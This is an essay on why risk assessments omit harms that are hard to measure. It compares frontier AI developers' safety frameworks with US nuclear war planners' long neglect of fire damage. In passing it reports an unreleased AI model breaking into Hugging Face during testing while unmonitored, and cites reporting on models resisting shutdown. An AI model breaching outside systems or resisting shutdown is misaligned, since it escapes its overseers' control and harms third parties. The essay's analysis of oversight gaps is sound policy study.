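# Systematic omission of hard-to-quantify harms in AI risk assessment

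## How a harm drops out of a risk assessment

In a risk assessment, an organisation lists the harms a planned action might cause, estimates how likely and severe each one is, and decides whether to go ahead. Engineers use risk assessments for dams, and regulators for drugs. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have used them too, mostly before releasing a new model.

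The procedure works best on harms that people already know how to count. For some harms, no accepted method gives a reliable number for size or likelihood. Assessors may badly overestimate or underestimate these hard-to-quantify harms. They may also omit a harm they know about by entering no figure for it, so that it adds nothing to the total or the verdict on which the decision rests. US nuclear war planners did this for half a century when they counted the damage a weapon does by blast but left out the damage it does by fire. Whether AI developers and lawmakers do something similar depends on how AI assessments work in practice.

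### From a list of harms to a decision

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when a model has them. The companies use different terms but work in nearly the same order.

A risk assessment starts with a short list of risks, and the later steps apply to that list. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says it considered a wide range of risks and then chose four domains where it thinks severe harm is most likely: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a joint category for automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers never intended). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, lists nearly the same four.

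For each item, the company writes a threat model, which describes a path from something a model can do to somebody getting hurt. Google works backwards along this path to find the minimum set of abilities a model would need for the harm to happen. That set becomes the threshold at which the framework requires action. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The threshold is defined by the model's ability rather than by the amount of damage in the world, so it is hard to set one for a harm that nobody can restate as a testable ability.

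Developers then run evaluations, which are tests that measure what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Google gives the model extra tools and computing power during testing to approximate what people will build with it later. It also sets an alarm level to warn that a model may cross the threshold before the next full assessment. OpenAI calls its automated tests proxies and treats a model's performance on them as a minimum estimate of its abilities, since better tools or prompting might draw out more. Outside experts may also attack the model to find what the automated tests missed.

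The company compares the results with the thresholds. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model met the first biological threshold because it could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the second, because it could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon. In *Path to Astra*, published the same month, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, because it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

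A company may still release a model that crosses a threshold. It adds safeguards and then judges the residual risk. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, and what other public models can already do. If those models are just as capable and less protected, Google judges that its own release adds little risk.

Executives make the final decision on whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide, and the board and an oversight trust must also approve if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the case for going ahead. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI announced a rewrite of that framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its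 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A decision can also fall between full approval and refusal. In September 2026, Google withheld its Gemini 4 Argon model from the public for the time being and restricted who could use it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### What a blank does to the sum

To see the effect of a missing number, suppose a company scores every harm on one scale and releases a model if the total is no more than 10. It has measured two harms, at 2 and 3. It knows of a third, but can say only that its score is between 0 and 40.

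| Entry for the third harm | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| blank | 5 | release |
| 0 | 5 | release |
| 5 | 10 | release |
| 6 | 11 | no release |
| 20 | 25 | no release |
| 40 | 45 | no release |

If *x* is the true score of the third harm, the total is 5 + *x*, and the model should pass only if *x* is 5 or less. Scores above 5, which cover 35 of the 40 points in the range, should stop the release. Leaving the score blank has the same effect as entering zero, the most favourable score possible.

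However, most of the probability may lie in a small part of the range. If the third harm has a nine-in-ten chance of scoring 0 and a one-in-ten chance of scoring 40, its average is 4 and the expected total is 9, so a company that goes by averages would release the model. A wide range therefore does not prove that the model should fail, but it does show where effort would be useful. Measuring the first two harms more finely will almost certainly not change the decision. For the third, the company only needs to know whether the score is above or below 5, which is much easier to find out than the exact score.

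Google, OpenAI and Anthropic assess each domain separately instead of adding up scores like this, and crossing a single threshold is enough to require action. Harms without a threshold still drop out. Under Google's rule, a model that reaches none of its thresholds "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk", because it should lack the abilities that severe harm requires. That inference is reasonable for harms that have thresholds, but the model also passes on every other harm, as if someone had assessed it and found zero.

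Manipulation is a current example. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for the other three categories on its list, but it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits much of the problem better than testing before it. OpenAI models therefore have no manipulation capability tier to cross before release, while Google models do. Google added the category in September 2025 and said it had built a new suite of evaluations for it, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes threat models and a threshold assessment for manipulation alongside those for weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI may be right that monitoring works better, but both companies looked at much the same harm and only Google found it ready for a threshold, so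 the nature of the harm cannot fully explain why OpenAI has not set one.

Developers sometimes rate a risk higher because they are uncertain about it. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. In the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", saying that recent incidents had made it less certain. In both cases the harm already had a threshold or a rating, but uncertainty about a harm that has neither does not change the assessment's conclusion.

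A harm that could once be measured can also become hard to measure. Axios reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased system known as Model 2, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

### Other reasons for a missing number

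When a risk assessment contains no figure for a harm, an outsider cannot tell from the omission alone why the figure is missing. The harm may be hard to measure, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

A risk assessment may omit a harm because nobody thought of it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, a group of scholars point to reports of mental and physical harm among chatbot users. Developers had built guardrails to block forbidden kinds of output, but some users held very long conversations, which made the model's safety training less effective. The scholars say developers had not anticipated this kind of use. If they are right, better measurement of the harms already listed would not have helped.

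A harm can also drop out because somebody considered it and judged it small. During testing in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed to the company underestimating what the model could do. The judgement was badly wrong, but events could show the error because there was an estimate to compare them with, which is missing when an assessment leaves a harm blank.

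A third possibility is that the harm has been assigned to another team or policy. Anthropic restricts its scaling policy to catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Google likewise limits its framework to severe risks and leaves the rest to its wider responsibility practices. Dividing the work this way is normal, since no assessment could cover everything, but a harm can still go unaddressed if the other team or policy doesn't cover it or has no power over the release.

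New York City's Local Law 144 is a fairly clear example, from outside the AI companies, of a harm left out specifically because it was considered hard to measure. The law requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, covering race, ethnicity and sex but not disability. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told a 2024 workshop that when advocates asked why, they were told disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (National Academies, 2025) includes her account.

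In practice, difficulty of measurement is often only one of several reasons for leaving a harm out. Anthropic has a threshold for models that automate research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, but for now it tests only for AI research. It says that this field is "more tractable to assess", but also that models are probably strongest there and that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats. OpenAI builds its weapons safeguards mainly around biology and chemistry. On nuclear weapons, it says that nobody can fully study the risk outside classified settings. It also says that a bomb-maker would need fissile material and specialised equipment, which affects how likely the harm is rather than how hard it is to measure.

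### Four questions for each case

Because the reasons mix, each later case, in AI or elsewhere, faces the same four questions:

1. Did the organisation know of the harm?
2. Was difficulty of measurement the reason it gave for leaving the harm out?
3. Did any other part of the decision count the harm?
4. Would counting it have changed the decision?

If the answer to the first question is no, the omission was an oversight. The question about reasons screens out harms that somebody judged small, and the next one screens out harms that somebody else was handling. The last question is whether the omission mattered. If the third harm in the invented example had ranged from 0 to 4, the total could never have passed 9, and leaving that harm out would have been sloppy but would not have mattered.

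New York City knew about disability bias by the time advocates raised it, if not earlier. Difficulty was the reason given for leaving it out of the audit that the city's law requires, though Givens's account is the only source for this. Other laws forbid disability discrimination in hiring, but the audit does not count it. Nobody knows whether counting it would have changed what any employer did, and nobody will know unless someone audits for it.

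The question about reasons needs the most care, because "too hard to measure" can mean that no method exists, that nobody wanted to pay for one, or that there was too little time before launch. At the same workshop, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University named cost as a significant barrier to evaluation and noted that concepts that resist easy measurement can cost more to assess. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind gave the addictive pull of chatbots as an example of a harm that is hard to measure but still worth measuring, and listed user testing, laboratory studies of people using the system, surveys and interviews as ways to do it. None of these gives the clean score of an automated test, but they might well show whether a harm falls above or below 5.

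### Why insist on numbers at all

There is a good case for letting only measurable harms decide, and it deserves stating at full strength.

Outsiders can check a number. In early 2026 Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, and it gave its evidence. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed the argument and some non-public material and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticised the rigour of the overall argument and Anthropic's interpretation of some of its results. METR would have had much less to examine if Anthropic had offered only its executives' impression that the risk was low.

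Numerical thresholds are also harder to change under pressure. If a company fixes a threshold a year ahead, it is harder to argue for loosening it in the week of a launch, and equally hard for a rival or a campaigner to argue for tightening it. Anthropic (2026), reviewing the first two and a half years of its policy, says the company developed better filters against weapons-related content because its own rules required them. The protection is limited because a company can rewrite its rules, and in the same announcement Anthropic separated what it will do alone from what it only recommends to the whole industry.

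Requiring a measurement limits speculation by putting the burden of proof on whoever claims the danger. Anyone can assert without evidence that some harm lies between 0 and 40. If every such assertion counted at its upper end, no models would ever pass, even those whose true score was 1, and their benefits would be lost without anyone having shown a danger. Legal scholars have debated this trade-off in risk regulation generally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which justifies its narrow thresholds as a way to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a capability that may never enable any harm, and so to avoid holding back useful models.

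In the workshop's main reply, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research said that people tend to measure what is easy to measure instead of what matters most. She traced the habit to a preference for concepts that allow precision, and argued that learning a little about a potentially serious risk is far better than learning nothing. Her argument answers the demand for precision but does not fully answer the worry about speculation, because someone must still decide how much evidence is enough.

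Developers seem to accept quite limited measurement for the harms they already assess. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" in practice than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are too weak to show that it is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models are released before such studies finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. A company that keeps biology on its list under those conditions has accepted that a harm can count without a decisive number, so it needs some further reason to exclude another harm for lacking one.

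## How US nuclear planners came to count blast and not fire

US nuclear war planners knew that atomic bombs start fires, because American teams had studied the ruins of Hiroshima. But from the late 1940s they ignored fire, on the grounds that nobody could predict it. Lynn Eden, a historian of nuclear weapons at Stanford University, has reconstructed how this happened. Eden (2004) argues in *City on Fire* that leaving fire out let the planners demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. The importance of the omission depends on the size of the bomb.

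### Blast, heat and mass fire

According to a passage from Eden's article reproduced in Isegoria's *City on fire* (2004), a nuclear weapon releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, more than 95 percent of it as intense light. The surrounding air absorbs this light and becomes a fireball. For a 300-kiloton weapon (equal in energy to 300,000 tons of TNT), the fireball grows to more than a mile across. It expands so fast that it squeezes the air ahead of it into a thin, dense shell, which travels outward as the blast wave.

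Engineers describe a blast wave mainly by its overpressure, the air pressure above the normal 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi). Overpressure crushes buildings, while the accompanying winds exert a separate "dynamic pressure" that throws people and knocks down trees. An overpressure of 5 psi puts more than 180 tons of force on one wall of a typical two-storey house, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's tutorial *A Nuclear Weapon Over Detroit or Leningrad*. Buildings of the same type tend to fail at about the same pressure, so an engineer who knows the pressure at some distance can predict fairly well which buildings there will stay standing.

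The fireball also gives off thermal radiation, the heat and light that burn skin and set things alight. In *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*, Postol writes that if a one-megaton (1,000-kiloton) weapon exploded high over Baltimore, people in Washington might see a fireball many times brighter than the noonday sun. The light arrives before the blast and shines through windows, igniting paper, curtains and upholstery. The blast wave then starts more fires by breaking gas mains and scattering burning material.

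When enough fires start at once over a large area, they can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm. Starr, Eden and Postol (2015) describe this process in *What would happen if an 800-kiloton nuclear warhead detonated above midtown Manhattan?* Hot air over the burning area rises and pulls in cooler air from every side. The incoming wind drives flames along the streets and into places where fires have barely started, and the separate fires merge within tens of minutes. In their scenario, the wind at the edge can uproot trees three feet thick, the air in the fire zone averages 400 to 500 degrees Fahrenheit, and the fire lasts three to six hours. People in deep basements probably suffocate or die of the heat.

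The burning city in that scenario releases 15 to 50 times as much energy as the bomb, which helps explain why engineers found fire harder to deal with than blast. Blast depends mostly on the weapon, but a mass fire also depends on the weather and what the city contains.

### Why larger weapons burn more than they crush

Blast and heat weaken with distance in different ways. The energy of a blast wave spreads through a volume of air. A weapon with eight times the yield can bring eight times the volume to a given pressure, but a sphere of eight times the volume has only twice the radius. The radius within which the blast reaches a given overpressure therefore grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, and the area inside it grows roughly with the two-thirds power.

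Light from an explosion spreads over the surface of a sphere instead of filling its volume. If a weapon of yield *W* gives off a fixed share *f* of its energy as heat, the heat reaching each square metre at distance *r* is *fW*/4π*r*², ignoring what the air absorbs. The radius within which the heat exceeds a given level, such as the level that ignites curtains, therefore grows with the square root of *W*, and the area within that radius grows in proportion to *W*.

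| Yield multiplied by | Blast radius | Blast area | Heat radius | Heat area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | × 2.0 | × 4.0 | × 2.8 | × 8 |
| 20 | × 2.7 | × 7.4 | × 4.5 | × 20 |
| 50 | × 3.7 | × 13.6 | × 7.1 | × 50 |

A modern 300-kiloton warhead has about 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, so its blast affects about 7 times the area and its heat about 20 times.

Air absorbs some of the heat, and more of it in haze or rain, so the square-root rule overstates the reach of large weapons. Eden estimates that 300 kilotons would burn 40 to 65 square miles. Scaling that range to 800 kilotons gives 107 to 173 square miles if area grows in direct proportion to yield, as the square-root rule implies, and 77 to 125 under the blast rule. Starr and colleagues' estimate for 800 kilotons is 90 to 152 square miles, which falls between the two, as expected. The comparison is rough because the two published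 estimates assume the bomb explodes at different heights.

Blast from small weapons can do damage further away than fire. Eden and Peter Zimmerman, who attacked Eden's book on other grounds, roughly agree on this. In *Book Review on Fire*, an exchange of letters in Physics Today, Zimmerman accepts that 20-kiloton weapons do damage at greater ranges by blast, while very large ones are primarily incendiaries. In the same exchange, Eden (2005) gives the yields of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs as 15 and 21 kilotons. Planners had data from only these two cities, both hit by relatively small weapons, so a rule based on that data would become less accurate as weapons grew.

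### One bomb over the Pentagon

Eden illustrated the size of the effect with a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. At Pentagon City, a shopping and office complex seven-tenths of a mile away, the overpressure would be about 36 psi, roughly the pressure directly under the Hiroshima bomb. Light from the fireball would already have melted the asphalt there. Within tens of minutes, a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles and kill nearly everyone in it.

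Published sources disagree about how far this fire would reach. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, gives the outer radius as 6.4 miles. A circle of that radius covers 129 square miles, about twice the largest area given in the same sentence. The blog post *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns* quotes the original article at length, with a radius of 3.5 to 4.6 miles. Circles of those sizes cover 38 and 66 square miles, so 6.4 must be a misprint.

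A rough calculation shows how much of this a blast-only estimate would miss. In the Office of Technology Assessment's example, a one-megaton weapon produces a little over 5 psi at four miles. By the cube-root rule, 300 kilotons would produce the same pressure at about 2.7 miles, a radius that encloses about 23 square miles. Fire would then destroy between about 1.8 and 2.9 times the area that blast does. The ratio depends on the height of the burst and the pressure taken as the threshold for destruction, but it is in line with Eden's description of a doubling of the damage as a "very conservative estimate".

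### From precision bombing to the Vulnerability Number

American air planners focused on blast before the atomic bomb existed. According to the Atomic Archive's review of Eden's book, *Whole World on Fire* (2005), they had settled on precision bombing before the Second World War. Bombers were to hit chosen installations, and planners asked how much blast it took to wreck each one. On this view, a fire that spread through the surrounding district was a by-product, welcome or not, and planners could not promise any damage from it.

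Planners had ample evidence about fire from the Second World War. One night of incendiary raids in July 1943 burned out more than five square miles of Hamburg within six hours, and fire caused about 80 percent of the structural damage to cities bombed from the air. General Curtis LeMay's bombers deliberately burned Tokyo and other Japanese cities. The air force was therefore familiar with fire as a weapon, but it did not build its peacetime prediction methods around it.

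After the war, survey teams recorded the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and analysts used such records to link types of building to the pressures that destroyed them. The earliest schemes for predicting atomic damage date from 1947 and 1948, according to the abstract of *City on fire* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2004). In those years the analysts also concluded that they could not predict fire damage because it depended on too many variables, such as the weather. This was probably a reasonable view at the time, since nobody had a working theory of mass fires, while blast damage was related to pressure in a fairly simple way.

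By the early 1950s, "Physical Vulnerability" analysts in Air Force intelligence had turned the blast data into a routine called the Vulnerability Number system. In outline, an analyst gave each type of target a code for how much blast it could withstand. A planner could then combine the code with the weapon's yield, burst height and likely miss distance to calculate the chance of a given level of damage. If the chance was too low, the planner could choose a larger weapon or add another. According to Burr, the system predicted blast damage with considerable accuracy. But the code did not record how easily a target would burn, so planners could use it to distinguish an oil depot from a concrete bunker only by how much blast each could withstand.

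Nuclear tests added to what analysts already knew about blast. On 17 March 1953, in Nevada, cameras recorded a nuclear blast tearing apart a wooden house known as House No. 1, and the pictures became some of the most famous of the nuclear age. The testers had made the house highly fire-resistant, and in other tests too they took pains to keep structures from catching fire. This made sense as experimental design, because a fire would have destroyed the evidence of blast damage. But tests run this way taught the analysts almost nothing about fire.

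The official handbooks reflect this focus on blast. *Structural Damage from Air Blast*, a chapter of the US government's public manual on nuclear effects, relates damage quantitatively to distance and yield. In the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Damage to Structures* (1972), a chapter of the military manual, the first six sections deal mainly with blast and shock. Fire appears mostly in the seventh section, at the end, which discusses fire in urban areas.

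### The organizational frame

Eden explains this history by what she calls an organizational frame, an organisation's settled way of deciding what counts as a problem or a solution. Her full definition, quoted in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* (Hughes, 2006), also covers how people represent a problem and what limits they place on possible answers. The Air Force had a blast frame, in which "How much damage will this weapon do?" meant "What pressure will it put on the target?" An analyst could answer the damage question fully without thinking about fire.

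A frame lasts because people build on it. Eden borrows the economists' idea of path dependency, in which past choices shape both how people understand a new situation and the surroundings in which they act. In this case money, data and expertise strengthened one another:

- Planners asked for blast predictions, so money went to blast research and to tests with pressure gauges.
- The tests produced data, which made the predictions better and gave planners more reason to trust them.
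- Civil engineers who understood blast found work and standing in the field, while the fire engineers who studied firestorms had comparatively little of either.
- When someone proposed adding fire, the experts in the room compared a method with years of tests behind it to one that hardly existed.

By that last step, fire itself seemed unpredictable. Analysts could truthfully say that they had no reliable way to predict it, but this was partly because the organisation had not paid for one. Secrecy made this worse, since few outsiders could see or criticise the method. *Whole World on Fire*, Bakich's short review of the book, adds that organisations become especially slow to change when the harm from staying the same is not immediately visible. In this case, no nuclear war occurred to show the planners that they were wrong.

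Other parts of the government studied fire, including the Army's Office of Civil Defense, which wanted to protect American cities. In 1967 its fire research contractors met in California to report on more than two dozen projects, including models of how fire spreads and an exploratory analysis of firestorms, according to the catalogue of the Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*. The same catalogue lists a technical memorandum on urban fire spread from the Air Force's own Physical Vulnerability Division. Planners used none of this research to calculate how many weapons a target needed.

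The civil defence work gives the planners some support. At least one study of how vulnerable American cities were to fire found the existing methods intuitive and of doubtful reliability, even for civil defence. The difficulty of estimating fire damage was therefore real, but civil defence officials responded to it by commissioning research, while the war planners left fire out.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, finds Eden's account persuasive and suggests that officials may also have feared that citizens would turn against nuclear weapons if they understood what fire would do. Eden writes that after 1945 planners did not want to think of nuclear weapons as incendiary weapons, and so did not try to develop a method for predicting fire damage. If that reluctance came first, the difficulty of measuring fire damage was partly an excuse for leaving it out.

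There is little evidence for Hughes's version. He offers it only as something he can imagine, and LeMay, for one, was not squeamish about burning cities. The planning method was also secret, so the public would not have learned of a fire term in it. A wish not to think about something would rarely be recorded in the files, though. The frame explains more of the record, particularly the fire-resistant house, but some of the people who worked within it may also have had a moral motive.

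### The objections of 1960 and 1961

Some people who did not share the planners' focus on blast noticed early what it left out. In 1952 analysts at RAND, the Air Force's civilian research arm, studied a five-megaton bomb dropped on a city and concluded that one must expect a firestorm as far as four miles out. Their findings reached President Truman. In February 1957 Captain John Morse, an aide to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study that criticised planners for ignoring "bonus" effects. According to the study, smaller weapons could do the required damage if planners counted all of a weapon's effects. Morse wrote that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. The only bonus effect he named was fallout, so his letter is evidence of resistance to counting side effects in general more than to counting fire.

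The dispute sharpened in 1960, when President Eisenhower approved a single war plan for all the services, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. A new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff drew it up in about four months. General Thomas Power ran the staff while commanding Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force. Most of his planners came from that command and used its methods. A full strike under the first plan, SIOP-62, would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets, according to the National Security Archive. The plan assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, which one bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated in 1945.

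Three senior officials objected within two weeks of one another. On 23 November 1960, an aide to Defense Secretary Thomas Gates wrote to Power that Gates thought the plan needed more work, because counting only blast had perhaps raised the number of weapons "unrealistically" and nobody had tried to include heat or radiation in the targeting. Two days later George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, reported after visiting Power's headquarters that the staff "used blast effects as the only criterion of damage" and neglected heat, the fires it would cause, and fallout.

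Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wrote to his senior officers on 4 December that the plan's standard of damage was so high that ruined plants in Hiroshima, which nobody ever repaired, would not have met it. He also thought it a mistake to count only blast, because "it is certain that there will be many firestorms" beyond the area of blast damage. Burke had his own reason to attack the plan, since he regarded the whole arrangement as an Air Force bid for power. Kistiakowsky had no such stake. Eisenhower told an aide that Kistiakowsky's briefing "frightened the devil out of me", but the president had only weeks left in office.

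When the Joint Chiefs of Staff then asked for comments on the plan, the Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commanders also wanted damage estimates to include fire and radiation. According to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), they said this would let planners direct less force at each target. Power thought the existing guidance was good enough for the next plan, and he attributed Kistiakowsky's conclusions to incomplete familiarity with the staff's procedures.

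The Joint Chiefs directed the staff to study its damage criteria, and the staff delivered the study on 3 June 1961. The analysts noted that the spread of fire depended on several conditions, and wrote that firestorms were "not a special characteristic of nuclear explosions" and "may or may not occur". As evidence they cited Nagasaki, where they believed the bomb had produced no firestorm. Eden disputes this, following the physicist Theodore Postol. Postol argues that the sides of Nagasaki's sloping valley acted like the walls of a fireplace and the slope like a flue, so the fire took a different shape from the one at Hiroshima. Two months after the study, a RAND physicist gave a House subcommittee a statement on fire, which RAND published as *Problems of Fire in Nuclear Warfare* (Hill 1961).

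So the planners did know of fire, and they gave difficulty of prediction as their reason for leaving it out. Whether that reason was good enough depends on what they did with other uncertain quantities. Strategic Air Command's historians recorded several:

- For aircraft losses to unknown enemy defences, commands disagreed about whether to use any figure at all. Power chose 1 percent for every 200 nautical miles.
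- For bad weather and darkness, he said the factor involved too many variables to be fully acceptable and could not be proved either way. He kept it.
- For losses of low-flying aircraft to unknown hazards, which planners called the "clobber factor", he decided that an accurate figure was too difficult to determine. He dropped it.
- For fallout on friendly countries, scientists disagreed about the right criteria, and the result depended on the wind. The staff calculated doses anyway and changed the size and height of some explosions in response.

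Difficulty alone therefore did not decide what went into the plan. Power said of weather that it was better to be pessimistic about American capability and plan accordingly. Leaving out fire fits this principle, because a planner who counts on fire and does not get it has failed to destroy the target. Leaving out the clobber factor contradicts it, since including that factor would have been the pessimistic choice. The fallout calculation is even harder to reconcile with the staff's answer on fire. It required a weather-dependent forecast, which the staff produced because the Joint Chiefs had set limits on the dose.

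### More weapons and more deaths

Leaving out fire can make a plan require more weapons. Suppose the plan demands a 90 percent chance of destroying a hypothetical factory, and one weapon has a 70 percent chance of doing so by blast. If two weapons succeed or fail independently, their combined chance is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91 percent, so the planner assigns two. Now suppose fire destroys the factory in a fraction *q* of the cases where blast does not. One weapon then succeeds with probability 0.7 + 0.3*q*, so one is enough to reach 90 percent if *q* is at least two-thirds.

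If fire is as regular as Eden believes, one weapon is enough, but if the chance of fire is 50 percent, one weapon gives only 85 percent and the planner still needs two. "May or may not occur" fits both cases. The staff didn't need to forecast each fire, but it needed a rough idea of whether the chance was above or below two-thirds. Large parts of the declassified copy of the 1961 study are blacked out, so the analysts may have made such an estimate, but nothing released so far contains one.

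Eden concludes in *Whole World on Fire* that the government built many more warheads, and more destructive ones, than its own plans required. It is hard to dispute that ignoring fire pushed warhead numbers up for cities, factories and other targets that burn. The effect is weaker for missile silos and similar hardened sites, which fire would barely touch and which the Air Force always put first. CISAC's *Underestimating nuclear weapons' effects can cause tragic repetition of past errors*, the summary of another of Eden's articles, allows for this by saying only that mass fire reaches substantially further than blast for "many targets of interest".

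The size of the effect is much less certain, because other choices also pushed the numbers up. Burr notes in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) that SIOP-62 aimed for an average 85 percent assurance that weapons would reach their targets, although the policy required only 75 percent. The next plan, SIOP-63, demanded a 90 percent expectation of severe damage to nuclear sites, which could take several weapons each. Admiral Roy Johnson, Power's deputy from 1961 to 1963, later said that overkill had built up Strategic Air Command's prestige and "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget". An organisation that benefits from needing more forces has little reason to look for effects that would increase the damage it expects from each weapon.

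It is also unclear whether the targets determined the number of weapons at all. The Pacific commander's representative complained in 1961 that the planners found a use for every weapon they had and committed them all to the largest possible first strike. If he was right, counting fire damage might have moved weapons from one target to another without removing any from the plan. It could still have affected the services' arguments for new weapons, since they could cite the plan's requirements. Eden's claim that omitting fire let planners demand a larger arsenal is easier to support than any specific estimate of how many warheads were unnecessary.

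Leaving out fire damage was cautious for planners who had to be sure of wrecking a factory, but for officials weighing whether to use the weapons, it was the most favourable assumption about how many people would die. In March 1957 Gerard Smith, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, briefed Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who had doubted that megaton strikes would cause tremendous destruction. Smith told him that a successful attack on the Soviet Union would cause tens of millions of casualties, and he described the devastation in terms of overpressure. Burr observes that the figure would have been even higher if Smith had included mass fire.

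## The attempt to add fire to the war plans, and the dispute over what it shows

In 1961 the planning staff wrote that firestorms "may or may not occur", and for almost twenty years hardly anyone in the Pentagon pursued the question. Harold Brode, the physicist who reopened it, recalled in a letter to Physics Today that he had spent the first few decades of his career refining the understanding of nuclear blast. By the late 1970s he was working at Pacific-Sierra Research, a California contractor, and had begun to ask whether anyone could also predict fire.

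### Brode's method

The Defense Nuclear Agency, the part of the Pentagon that studied weapons effects, became Brode's main sponsor. The Nautilus Institute's catalogue of his papers traces the work over a decade. In March 1980 he and his colleague Richard Small reviewed the physics of large urban fires and presented a research plan to the agency. Longer reports followed in December 1980 and April 1982. By July 1989 Brode and four co-authors had described a full method for urban and industrial targets in two volumes, one of them classified. It covered fires lit by the heat of the fireball, "disruption fires" started by the blast, and the spread of fire afterwards.

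A later report fitted the method to the Vulnerability Number system, the code that planners already used for blast. The report included 288 examples and a complete computer program. Planners could have kept their existing way of working and used a second number alongside the one for blast.

A 1990 study for the agency, which Burr cites from Eden's book, put the radius of fire damage at "2 to 5 times larger" than that of blast. The ratio depends on how strong the building is. In the Pentagon example, fire would reach 3.5 to 4.6 miles and a blast of 5 psi about 2.7 miles, a ratio of 1.3 to 1.7, which is below the study's range. A building that fails only at 36 psi, however, would survive the blast beyond seven-tenths of a mile, so fire would reach at least five times as far. Planners therefore had most to gain from counting fire when the target was a sturdy building with plenty inside to burn.

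### Many ignitions, or one fire spreading

Brode and Small made their central claim in a 1983 report that Burr excerpts. They argued that a nuclear explosion lights so many fires at once that a large area fire is sure to develop quickly. They said weather and civil defence would still cause some uncertainty, but that fire predictions could be "as reliable as corresponding blast damage predictions".

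A toy calculation, much simpler than anything Brode used, shows why the number of ignitions matters. Suppose one building catches fire, and the fire has to cross ten streets to reach a factory. If the probability of crossing each street is 0.9, the probability of reaching the factory is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. If the probability for each street is 0.8, the fire reaches the factory only 11 percent of the time. Nobody knows the wind, gaps and roofing of a foreign city well enough to tell 0.8 from 0.9, so a forecast from a single ignition is unreliable.

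Now suppose the fireball starts 100 separate fires on the factory's own block, and each has a probability *s* of spreading to the whole block. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰⁰.

| Chance that one ignition takes hold (*s*) | Chance that the block burns |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.997% |
| 0.05 | 99.4% |
| 0.005 | 39% |

An analyst who estimates *s* at 0.10 when the true value is 0.05 still gets the right answer about the block. The argument no longer holds in the bottom row. All the ignitions share the same weather, so heavy fog could lower *s* everywhere at once, and there are fewer ignitions towards the edge of the fire, where the heat is weaker. One would therefore expect a core that almost certainly burns and a band around it that may or may not. Eden's estimate for the Pentagon, 40 to 65 square miles, roughly fits this pattern.

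The winds add to the effect. Once the fires merge, the strength of the wind they draw in depends on the heat rising from the whole area and very little on which building caught first. For this reason, Eden (2006) calls Brode's approach a "large-scale regional analysis" in *Response to My Critics*.

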